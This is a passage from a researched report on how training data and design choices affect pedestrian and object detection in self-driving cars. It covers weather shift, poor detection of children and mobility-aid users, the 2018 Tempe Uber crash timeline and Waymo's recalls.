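| ACDC night | 58.5 | 59.2 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| ACDC rain | 65.2 | 46.0 | 73.5 | 63.5 |
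| ACDC snow | 59.2 | 38.0 | 69.3 | 70.5 |

On night images, the copy trained on fog scored 40.7% and the copy trained on night images scored 59.2%. Both learned from the same number of images, taken on Swiss roads with the same model of camera, so the 18.5-point difference comes almost entirely from the conditions. Camera position may account for some of it, because the researchers mounted the camera outside the windscreen at night and behind it in fog.

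Fog was the worst condition for recognising people, although night had the lowest average over all 19 classes. The night average was low partly because buildings, vegetation and sky are hard to make out in the dark. When the network was trained and tested on the same condition, its IoU for "person" was 53.5% in fog, 67.4% at night, 70.8% in rain and 78.2% in snow. Sakaridis and colleagues suggest that fog reduces the contrast of distant people, who already cover few pixels.

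The network that is most accurate in the conditions it was trained on isn't always the most accurate in unfamiliar ones. HRNet was the most accurate of four networks when all were trained on ACDC, but the least accurate when they were trained only on Cityscapes. The researchers suspected that HRNet had learned the peculiarities of Cityscapes too closely. Adding ACDC's bad-weather images to its Cityscapes training didn't make it less accurate in good weather, and it scored 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC.

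Unlabelled images were a poor substitute for labelled ones. Of eight methods that used unlabelled images to adapt a network from Cityscapes to ACDC, most made it worse. The best raised its score from 38.0% to 45.7%, while a network of the same design reached 47.1% with just 100 labelled images. But each image took more than three hours to label on average, so 100 would take more than 300 hours at that rate.

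### Newer and more broadly trained detectors

These experiments used networks from 2021 or earlier. OpenAD reported more recent results for listed objects in 2025. Co-DETR, which uses cameras, and BEVFusion, which also uses lidar, were both trained on nuScenes. On other data, Co-DETR lost 43% of its average recall and BEVFusion lost 66%.

The scenes from the other datasets don't seem inherently harder. YOLO-World, an open-vocabulary detector trained on large collections of general images, scored slightly higher on them than on nuScenes. Its broad training seems to have protected it from the change of source, but Co-DETR still found more of the listed objects in unfamiliar scenes, even after its drop in performance.

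Car size also doesn't easily explain BEVFusion's drop in performance, because OpenAD judges a 3D box's position by its centre, so a box of the wrong size could easily pass. The unfamiliar arrangement of cameras and lidar is a more likely cause, although OpenAD didn't test it separately.

### Whether staying in one city solves the problem

A robotaxi company can record its training data on the streets it serves, with the sensors its cars carry, and keep the cars inside a mapped area. It could reasonably object that its cars are never trained in Karlsruhe and then driven in California. Schmidt and colleagues, some of whom work at BMW, write that current systems work reliably only within such boundaries, on particular types of road and in particular weather.

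Confining a self-driving car to a fixed area removes much of the shift that Wang and colleagues measured. The cars, junctions and road signs inside the boundary are mostly the ones in the training data, and one company can make all its annotators follow the same rules. If the detector does badly on a particular street, engineers can label more scenes from that street. The result with ten labelled scenes suggests that a small number can substantially improve detection of common classes.

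Cars confined to a mapped area still encounter fog and darkness. The company can train on images of both, and HRNet's results on the combined datasets suggest that this works well if there are enough labelled images. Rare local weather is harder to train for. In a city where it snows once in several years, the company may have almost no snow images of its own and would have to get them from elsewhere or simulate them. It could also suspend the service, but fog or heavy rain can start while passengers are on board, and the car still has to find a safe place to stop. Familiar roads can also flood, as one did in the case that led to a Waymo recall.

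Sensors also change, as dirt builds up on them and the company eventually replaces them with newer models. Its old recordings then show the right streets but come from a different sensor. The detector trained on Lyft's data gives some idea of how much accuracy could fall as a result. Although its training data came from neighbouring Palo Alto, its 3D score on Waymo was 21 points below that of the detector trained on Waymo, and giving each car its true size closed less than half of the gap.

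The road users inside the operating area also change, as manufacturers release new models and visitors bring vehicles from elsewhere. In WildDash 2, unusual vehicles and clothing lowered panoptic quality by 12.3%, but the dataset has too few images of them for the result to be statistically significant. Restricting cars to one area also doesn't add classes to the model's list, so a model with no class for horse-drawn carriages won't gain one however often the cars pass them.

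## Road users who do not fit the pedestrian and cyclist classes

Nearly every driving dataset has a class for pedestrians, and most have one for cyclists. Wheelchair users, scooter riders, people pushing bicycles and children fit these classes badly because they differ from a typical pedestrian or cyclist in shape, size or movement. A dataset may leave them out of the training labels, merge them into "pedestrian", or include too few examples for a detector to learn from.

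| Road user | Treatment in the main datasets | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | nuScenes' annotators box them, but its benchmark drops the boxes; Cityscapes puts wheelchairs in an unscored leftover class | left out, and rare |
| Walker and cane users | usually no class apart from "pedestrian" | merged |
| Scooter riders | nuScenes' benchmark drops them; KITTI puts Segways in "Misc" | left out |
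| People pushing a bicycle | no class of their own | merged, or split into a person and a bicycle |
| Children | nuScenes' annotators label them, but its benchmark merges them with adults | merged, and rare |

The people in this table are often the most vulnerable in a collision. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction at Traffic* (Ni, Kühnel and Jiang, 2025) cites a death rate in car accidents 36% higher for wheelchair users than for standing pedestrians.

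### Mobility aids in a Montréal car park

In *PMMA*, the most detailed test of detectors on mobility aids, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers in a car park at Polytechnique Montréal and annotated more than 28,000 images with nine categories of people. When one person pushed another in a wheelchair, the annotators drew separate boxes around the pair, the pusher and the person seated.

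Graduate student volunteers acted out every scene, taking turns with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes. None of them uses a mobility aid in daily life. The researchers recorded three videos, 35 minutes in all, on a single day, using a camera on a four-metre pole that looked down on an area marked out with traffic cones. The images therefore show what the equipment looks like, but not how disabled people move through traffic or how they appear from a car.

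Liu and colleagues further trained seven detectors, all pretrained on COCO's everyday photographs, on about 22,000 of the new images and tested them on 5,156 others. The table gives average precision (AP) over a range of IoU thresholds for the three best detectors, then the lowest and highest scores among all seven. The other four detectors were CenterNet, RT-DETR, DETR and DINO.

| Category | YOLOX | Faster R-CNN | Deformable DETR | All seven |
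|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian without an aid | 44.1 | 36.5 | 39.7 | 23.1–44.1 |
| Cane user | 8.8 | 8.7 | 14.0 | 4.7–14.0 |
| Walker user, walking | 34.4 | 52.2 | 23.8 | 8.4–52.2 |
| Walker user, resting | 53.9 | 48.6 | 45.6 | 37.6–53.9 |
| Wheelchair user alone | 72.2 | 62.2 | 69.5 | 34.9–72.2 |
| Person pushing an empty wheelchair | 27.3 | 44.2 | 40.5 | 12.7–44.2 |
| Pusher and seated person together | 74.4 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 42.2–74.4 |
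| Pusher only | 59.9 | 58.5 | 57.6 | 26.3–59.9 |
| Seated person only | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.3 | 35.9–70.8 |
| **Mean** | 49.5 | 49.4 | 47.4 | 27.8–49.5 |

The detectors scored by far the lowest on cane users. They often confused cane users with unaided pedestrians, probably because a cane is thin. Even at an IoU threshold of 0.5, where a loosely fitting box counts, AP for cane users ranged from 11 to 27, compared with 52 to 66 for unaided pedestrians. The detectors also often confused wheelchair users with walker users. They scored lower on people pushing an empty wheelchair than on the other wheelchair categories, and Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the scene looks much like a person pushing an occupied one.

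As with OpenAD, a detector can score low here even when it detects people, because a cane user labelled "pedestrian" counts as a miss. The car would still have a person to avoid. The high scores for wheelchair users are encouraging because they show that common detectors can learn the shape of a wheelchair from labelled examples, but they don't show how a detector trained on an ordinary driving dataset, with no wheelchair boxes, would treat one.

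In the test set, all 2,368 boxes around people wheeling themselves belong to two tracks, one in each test video, so the score for this group depends on only two examples.

The researchers then passed the boxes from the five best detectors to three trackers (ByteTrack, BoT-SORT and OC-SORT) and measured HOTA, a score that combines finding people with keeping each one's identity. On a video with no images in the training set, YOLOX scored 52.6 to 54.9, depending on the tracker. Replacing YOLOX with Deformable DETR lowered the best score to 39.0, so the choice of detector mattered more than the choice of tracker. Even the best combination broke 35 true tracks into 451. Each break erases the history that a predictor uses to judge where someone is heading.

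On the other test video, the best HOTA was 79.4. That video is much shorter, so there were fewer chances to lose track of someone. The detectors had also trained on 13,248 images from the same recording, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would work in a new place.

### An earlier dataset of web photographs

An older dataset, BGVP, has more varied people but coarser categories. *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (Sharma, Hade and Tian, 2022) describes its 2,000 public-domain images from the web, most of them street scenes, with 5,932 bounding boxes.

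| Class | Boxes | AP of the best detector, YOLOX |
|---|---|---|
| Children without a disability | 1,646 | 56.4 |
| Elderly people without a disability | 815 | 52.4 |
| People with a disability | 942 | 68.0 |
| Everyone else ("non-vulnerable") | 2,529 | 47.8 |

Of the five trained detectors, YOLOv4 had the highest AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, with 80.0, followed by YOLOX (77.8), Faster R-CNN (73.3), EfficientDet (70.5) and YOLOv5 (70.0). YOLOX had the highest AP, 56.2, when scores were averaged over 0.5 and stricter thresholds. All five did badly on dark images and often missed people of every class.

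People with a disability were the easiest class for YOLOX to detect, although BGVP contains far fewer of them than of "non-vulnerable" adults. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the regular shapes of wheelchairs and canes helped. PMMA's results support this for wheelchairs but not for canes. BGVP puts both in one class with walkers, crutches and scooters, so its score can't show which aids were easy to detect.

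The scores for elderly people are hard to interpret because the first author assigned people to this class if they looked 50 or older. Two of the detectors often labelled them "non-vulnerable", but a human annotator might well have made the same mistakes. The test set is also small, at 196 images.

Neither dataset has a separate score for scooter riders. PMMA has no scooters, and BGVP mentions them only in its list of disability aids. Riders of electric scooters should be tested separately because they stand upright like pedestrians but can travel as fast as cyclists. Suppose a rider comes out from behind a parked van at 20 km/h and the detector labels her a pedestrian. Until the tracker has measured her speed, a predictor that relies on the label might use a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, when she is actually travelling at 5.6 metres per second.

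### Why detectors miss children

Children have an ordinary human shape, and most detectors are supposed to detect them as pedestrians. In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandão (2019) checked whether they do, using published results for 33 detection methods on a set of urban photographs. He labelled each person as a child or an adult. About 41 of the 589 people in his test (7%) were children.

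Twenty-seven of the methods, including the 24 most accurate, missed a larger share of the children than of the adults. The average gap was about 4 percentage points, and about 7 for those 24. (The paper prints the gaps as 0.04 and 0.07 percentage points, but its other figures show that these are fractions.) The most accurate method missed children almost twice as often as adults, yet it found more of the children than the next-best method. A developer who cared only about equal treatment might therefore choose a detector that is worse at detecting both children and adults.

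Brandão's photographs were not taken from cars, and he labelled them alone. In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test of eight detectors on four datasets of driving images: CityPersons, BDD100K, and the day and night sets of EuroCity Persons. Two annotators labelled the age and gender of people who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed. Of the 20,115 people with an age label, only 591 (3%) were children.

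The table gives miss rates at an IoU threshold of 0.5 from the study's 2024 version, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*. The first four models are general object detectors, and the rest are designed to detect pedestrians.

| Detector | Adults | Children | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% | 8.3% | 4.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.9% | 3.3% |
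| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 42.6% | 44.0% |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 61.4% | 64.8% |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 52.9% | 54.9% |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 59.7% | 59.4% |
| **Average** | 23.8% | 43.9% | 30.2% | 29.7% |

Every detector missed children significantly more often than adults, by 20 percentage points on average. At night, the average miss rate was 63% for children and 38% for adults. The overall gap between men and women was 1.2 points, which is not statistically significant, but at night detectors missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men, a significant difference.

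The later version of the study does not support the finding in the 2023 title. The 2023 version reported that detectors missed dark-skinned people 7.5 points more often than light-skinned people. In the later version, detectors missed light-skinned people 0.4 points more often on average, and for three of the four general detectors the difference in that direction was significant. The skin-tone labels cover only BDD100K and include 789 dark-skinned people. Moura (2022), in *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, a brief for the Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund, cites other research that found lower precision for darker skin, so the question remains open. The result for children is much firmer because it appears in both versions of the study and with Brandão's older methods.

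The cause is less certain. A child takes up fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance, and children are rare in driving images. Brandão adds that children run, play and bend down more than adults do. Different causes would need different remedies, such as sharper cameras or more images of children.

Height affects how far away a detector can find someone because, in a simple camera, a person's height in pixels is *fH*/*d*, where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *H* the person's height and *d* the distance. Suppose *f* is 1,000 and a detector reliably finds people once they are 50 pixels tall. It will find an adult of 1.75 metres at 35 metres, but a child of 1.10 metres only at 22 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h that takes half a second to respond and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs almost 21 metres to stop. It would stop about 14 metres short of the adult but only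 about 1 metre short of the child. The child is therefore in more danger even if the detector is equally reliable for everyone who appears 50 pixels tall.

Li and colleagues favour the explanation based on size. They show that children's bounding boxes never exceed 400 pixels in height and 200 in width, and that the boxes of people the detectors missed stay within the same limits. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because missed people would also often have small boxes if the real cause were children's rarity.

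The researchers also repeated the test with only 80%, 60%, 40% or 20% of the adults, and the gap hardly changed, so the number of adults in the test doesn't explain it. These repeats don't test the effect of rarity in training, because the detectors were the same each time. Removing adults from the test at random should leave their miss rate about the same.

Two experiments would separate the causes. First, researchers could compare how often detectors miss children and adults of the same height in pixels. If size were the whole explanation, detectors would miss the child at 20 metres in the example about as often as an adult at 32. Second, researchers could train copies of one detector on the same number of people but with different shares of children. In BGVP, children account for 28% of the boxes, and YOLOX scored higher on them than on "non-vulnerable" adults. This is only a hint, because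 the children in web photographs may also be larger and easier to see than those in dashcam images.

### The wheelchair user who travels backwards

More examples don't necessarily help if they all show the same behaviour. The best-known illustration is in *Start Your Machine Learning Engines and Race to the Edge!*, where Jutta Treviranus of the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Canada describes a friend, Adam, who has cerebral palsy and pushes himself backwards in his wheelchair with his feet. He moves faster than most pedestrians, looks over his shoulder and doesn't travel in a straight line. People evidently misread him too, since well-meaning passers-by may grab his wheelchair at intersections and turn it round.

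Moura retells the story of a researcher who showed images of such a friend, this time described as a woman, to a model for self-driving vehicles. The model failed to recognise her as a person and indicated that the vehicle should continue through the intersection, where it would have hit her. In the usual version of the story, more training data then made the models more confident in the wrong action.

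A calculation shows how the sequel could be true. Suppose a predictor is trained on *n* wheelchair users, all travelling in the direction they face. One standard estimate of the probability that the next one will do the same is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 95% after 20 examples and 99.95% after 2,000. The extra data makes the predictor more accurate for most wheelchair users, but also more confident in its wrong prediction about Adam. A few labelled examples of people travelling backwards would lower that confidence, but a collection of ordinary street scenes may not contain any.

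Moura calls the story anecdotal evidence. It can show that a failure is possible and worth testing for, but not how common the failure is. Moura gives no model names, number of images or confidence scores, so nobody can repeat the test from that description. The retelling also combines two errors, failing to recognise a person and choosing to drive on. A car with lidar might register an obstacle in either case.

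Moura argues that such failures come from developers' choices, not from some people being harder to identify. The argument is persuasive in the case of Adam, whom nobody had thought to include. It is less convincing for a distant child or a thin cane, because the camera captures less detail of them, although developers also choose the camera.

### One class for people or several

Developers could give wheelchair users, walker users and children their own classes or put everyone in a single "person" class. Each choice has drawbacks for detection, prediction and privacy.

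For detection alone, a single class is usually safer than several. Suppose a detector gives a cane user a probability of 0.45 for "pedestrian", 0.40 for "cane user" and 0.15 for background. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, neither class passes, so the detector draws no box around the person. Yet the two probabilities add up to 0.85, which is above the threshold. Splitting people into classes also leaves fewer training examples of each, and some classes may have very few. Ni and colleagues, who annotated 11,196 thermal images from an intersection, warn that this kind of imbalance leads to poor detection of rare classes.

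Fine-grained classes can also remove people from the training labels. Sharma and colleagues didn't box distant pedestrians whose category they couldn't determine, so these people count as background in training. An annotator who only had to decide whether something was a person could have boxed many of them.

A single class protects wheelchair users only if it includes them, and the nuScenes benchmark's doesn't.

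The main reason to keep finer labels is to predict what people will do. Gavrila, whose group develops prediction software, told Communications of the ACM that self-driving vehicles used to register pedestrians only as moving dots, without any deeper analysis of what they were likely to do. Sharma and colleagues argue that a vehicle should detect when a pedestrian is a child, because a child of five or six may act unpredictably even beside an adult. Ni and colleagues use finer classes to control traffic lights. Their system gives people with a wheelchair, rollator, crutches or walking stick up to 6 extra seconds of green and people with visual impairments up to 8, which it couldn't do if it labelled them all only as "person".

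But a finer label can make a forecast worse even when the label is correct, as it would for Adam if the predictor had learned that wheelchair users move slowly and face forwards. As with the deer, the label matters most before someone starts to move. The planner should allow for a wide range of movements by anyone in a wheelchair.

Annotators must also decide whether to draw one box or two around a person pushing a bicycle, as Elaine Herzberg was when the Uber test car killed her in Tempe. Ni and colleagues have a class called "person with bicycle" and draw one box around both, as they do for a person and a wheelchair. They argue that the position of each helps the detector find the other. With separate boxes, the detector can still report the person if it misses the bicycle. The planner must account for the full width of the pair, their movement together at walking pace, and the possibility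 that the person will get on and ride.

A sensible compromise is to detect "person" first and treat age, mobility aid or bicycle as extra information. The software could add the probabilities of all the person classes before applying the threshold, then use the finer labels only for prediction. This would prevent the loss in the cane example. Annotators would need to record the finer labels where they can, and use a general "person" label for anyone they can't classify further. None of these studies compared this arrangement with a single class on the same driving images, so the gain in recall is unmeasured.

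More specific labels make the privacy problem worse. Moura warns that disabled people already face excessive surveillance and that data about their disabilities can expose them to discrimination. Brandão notes that some countries may restrict photographs of children. Thermal cameras offer some protection, since faces are hard to recognise in Ni and colleagues' images, but neighbours could probably still identify a man who travels backwards in a wheelchair. A car could use the label "wheelchair user" for a few seconds and store only "person", but the company would still need recognisable examples to train the detector. Moura wants rules to stop companies from using synthetic data as a substitute for better data on disabled people.

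## What crash and recall records show

The tests described so far score detectors on stored images, where missing a person only lowers the score. Crash investigations and recall filings concern complete vehicles on public roads, so they could show whether such errors hurt anyone. They seldom do, because several parts of the software must work correctly for a car to detect a person and brake, and companies rarely publish enough detail to tell which part failed.

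### How to trace a crash to training data

If a self-driving car hits a loose horse, investigators can trace step by step how its software processed the horse.

1. Did a camera, lidar or radar record the horse? If not, the fault lies with the sensors or with whatever hid the horse from them.
2. Did the detector draw a box around the horse, and which class did it assign? A missing box or a wrong class may come from the training data.
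3. Did the software forecast the horse's path correctly? A wrong forecast may come from the wrong class, from the recordings that the predictor learned from, or from a rule that an engineer wrote.
4. Did the car brake or steer in time? If everything before this went well, the fault lies in planning or control, and more pictures of horses wouldn't have helped.

A failure at the second or third step is a reason to suspect the training data, but it isn't proof. The detector might have missed the horse because the image was too dark, or found it with a confidence just below the threshold. To be sure, engineers would have to add labelled horses to the training set, retrain the model with nothing else changed, and replay the recording of the crash. If the new model finds the horse in time and the rest of the software then brakes, the gap in the data was a cause of the crash, though perhaps not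 the only one, since a different repair might also have prevented it.

The replay requires the company's recording, training set and software, so outsiders can't do it. They have to rely on what investigators and manufacturers publish.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, with a human operator at the wheel to supervise it. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame. Uber gave the NTSB the car's data.

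Uber's software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. Herzberg was crossing from the car's left, and the car was in the right-hand lane.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed | Class assigned to Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | other (from lidar) | stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | vehicle | stationary |
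| 3.9 | 72 km/h | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | alternately vehicle and other | alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 72 km/h | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | bicycle | in the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | bicycle | in the car's lane |

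The sensors recorded her early enough for the car to stop. The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. At the speed it was travelling, a car that takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 39 metres to stop.

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. The changes of label did more harm than any one wrong label because of how Uber's software predicted movement. It gave most classified objects a likely goal, such as continuing along a lane, and combined that goal with the object's earlier positions. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using those earlier positions. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary.

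At 2.6 seconds before impact, for example, the label changed to "bicycle". The software had no history for the bicycle, so it predicted that it would stay where it was. A tenth of a second later the label was unchanged, and the software could combine a very short history with the usual goal of a bicycle in a lane, which is to travel along it. It predicted that the bicycle would pass beside the car. Herzberg had by then been walking towards the car's lane for three seconds, but the software was no longer using her earlier positions, which showed this.

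A tracker that did not use the labels could have predicted her path much better. If she was walking at 1.4 metres per second, it would have measured 1.4 metres of sideways movement between 5.2 and 4.2 seconds before impact. Extending that movement in a straight line would have put her almost 6 metres further across the road, in the car's path when it arrived.

Even if the software had labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross. It assigned pedestrians no goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict from their measured speed that they would cross, but only if it detected them continuously and kept labelling them pedestrians. The NTSB attributes the failure to label Herzberg a pedestrian to her location, because Uber's design did not account for people who cross away from a crosswalk. If her location made the correct label less likely,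 adding pictures of people with bicycles to the training data might not have corrected the error.

It is still reasonable to suspect the training data, although neither the board's statement of probable cause nor its list of findings mentions it. A classifier trained on few examples of people pushing bicycles across dark roads might well switch between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", none of which fits, but the switching could have other causes. Discarding an object's tracking history when its class changed was plainly a design choice. Uber later changed the software to keep that history, which might have prevented the crash even with the same unstable labels.

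Uber had also designed the software to wait one second before braking in an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Its engineers defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking force that built up faster than a set limit. Uber told investigators it had feared that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The software did not warn the operator when the delay began. If braking within those limits could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, without trying to reduce the severity of the impact.

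The one-second delay began 1.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, when it was about 22 metres away. Stopping from 70 km/h at 7 metres per second squared takes almost 27 metres, so without the delay the car would still have hit her, but at roughly 28 km/h instead of 63 km/h. This assumes full braking from the first instant. Uber limited how fast braking could build up, and with that limit the car would have hit her at about 56 km/h, so removing the delay alone would have made little difference. Uber later allowed the software to brake as hard as its limits permitted even when braking could only make a collision less severe.

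The operator was supposed to compensate for all these limitations. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her last downward glance began 6 seconds before the impact and lasted about 5 seconds. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

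The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, cyclists and large animals, switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. However, Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that the system detected her once she was within 50 metres. The simulation therefore shows that there was time to brake, but not whether Volvo's detector would have recognised a woman with a bicycle at night.

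### Two collisions with one pickup

In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody.

Waymo filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, for a recall of 444 vehicles. The company describes the defect as a wrong prediction of how a towed pickup would move. It doesn't mention a missed detection or a misclassification, and the cars may well have labelled the pickup correctly as a vehicle.

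This resembles the earlier example of a car on a trailer, where the label is right but leads to a wrong expectation. Nearly every vehicle travels roughly in the direction of its wheels, but this one faced backwards and trailed to one side of the truck pulling it. Recorded traffic would include very few vehicles like it, so a gap in the predictor's training data is a plausible explanation. A hand-written rule about how vehicles move could also have produced the error. Waymo entered "NR", for "not reported", in the recall form's field for the cause.

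Waymo began installing corrected software nine days after the collisions. It hasn't said whether its engineers retrained the predictor or changed a rule, so the speed of the repair doesn't show whether training data caused the failure.

The second collision also shows how a mistake can repeat across a fleet. Two human drivers coming up behind the pickup might have judged it differently, but robotaxis with the same software are likely to misjudge an unusual object in the same way until the company stops them or updates the software.

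### Waymo's recalls in 2026

Waymo issued at least four more recalls in 2026. The vehicle counts below are the number of cars with the recalled software, not the number that did something wrong. In the flood and construction filings, Waymo put the share of cars with the defect at 100%, because every car with the software has the defect.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Failure of recognition? |
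|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads, May | 3,791 | slowed for flood water but did not stop | no, by Waymo's account |
| Freeway construction zones, June | 3,871 | drove past ramp-closure signs or between cones | yes in Phoenix, possibly in the Bay Area |
| Closed freeway lanes, November | 4,488 | entered closed lanes and kept driving | unclear |
| Police hand signals, November | 4,488 | stopped for an officer, then moved off too soon | apparently not of the officer or the signal |

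The flood recall followed a single event on 20 April, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and continued at reduced speed. Uncertainty in perception may have contributed, because a camera can show that a road is flooded without showing how deep the water is. But the software had enough information to treat the water as a possible danger, and the defect Waymo reported is that the car could slow without stopping. As a temporary remedy, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive in weather likely to cause floods.

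Construction zones are the clearest case of failed recognition. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April, five of them on one day, in which cars did not recognise signs that closed a ramp and drove past them into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo says that in these events the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone.

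The two explanations require different repairs. If a car recognises the roadworks but swerves into them to avoid something else, engineers have to change how the planner weighs one danger against another. If it doesn't recognise them, more labelled examples of roadworks might help. Waymo's new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company also improved how it kept its cars out of planned roadworks. Since it made these changes together and published no separate results for each, nobody outside the company can tell how much the recognition failures contributed.

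Even in Phoenix, the missing examples may have been of lane closures rather than of individual objects. Labelled traffic cones are plentiful, as the SearchAD counts showed. But a detector can identify every cone correctly and still miss that a row of them closes a lane, because that depends on how the cones are arranged. Recordings of many different lane closures might teach it this if annotators marked which lanes were closed, but adding "cone" to a class list wouldn't.

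Closed-lane incidents continued after the June remedy. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. When it filed the closed-lane recall in November, it was still working on a permanent remedy.

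In another freeway incident, a Waymo car tried to pass a rolling roadblock. In this manoeuvre, police cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold back the traffic behind them, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*. The car may have classified the police vehicle correctly and still treated it as a slow vehicle to overtake because, as with the cones, identifying an object correctly isn't enough to understand what the manoeuvre means.

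The hand-signal recall involves a different problem, a blocked view. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a Waymo car stopped on 8 May when an officer directing traffic signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A Reuters article in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, confirms that the car followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view.

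A crash report from Austin, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, may describe the same collision. In that report, too, a Waymo car stopped at a junction controlled by police in May 2026, then drove on and collided. The exact day is blacked out, so the match is uncertain. The report lists a speed of 8 mph (13 km/h) and no injuries.

If AutoSpies' account is right, the car recognised both the officer and the gesture but stopped obeying the instruction once the officer was out of view. The Tempe car also failed to use something it had already observed, but for a different reason. Training on more images of police officers would not have helped either car.

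An earlier recall was similar. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove on before the lights went off. The cars had evidently detected something they had to stop for. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's software update had fixed the problem. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations under investigation took place after Waymo said it had installed the update.

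The same article mentions federal investigations into a Waymo car that struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The car may have failed to detect the child, as detectors often do in tests. It could also have detected the child at once but had no time to stop, if the child ran out from behind something. Only a timeline like the one from Tempe would show which happened.

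None of the recalls described here concerns a wheelchair user, an animal or a horse-drawn carriage, perhaps because Waymo's cars handle them well or seldom meet them.

### What a good crash rate leaves out

By February 2024, Waymo's cars had travelled over 10 million miles without a driver, and the company reported significantly fewer injury crashes than human drivers had in the same cities. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives later company figures of 80% fewer crashes with injuries, 91% fewer with serious injuries and 92% fewer involving pedestrians. In Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer claims twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, which is equivalent to the same 92%. By November 2026, Rivers notes, the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes.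 These are all Waymo's own comparisons, but even half the claimed reduction in pedestrian crashes would be a large benefit.

An average over all pedestrians can still hide a high risk to a few of them. Suppose human drivers injure 100 pedestrians over a certain distance, one of whom uses a wheelchair. A self-driving fleet with a 92% lower injury rate would injure 8 over the same distance. If 3 of those 8 used wheelchairs, the fleet would be three times as dangerous as human drivers to wheelchair users and about 95% safer for other pedestrians, but the published figure would still be 92%.

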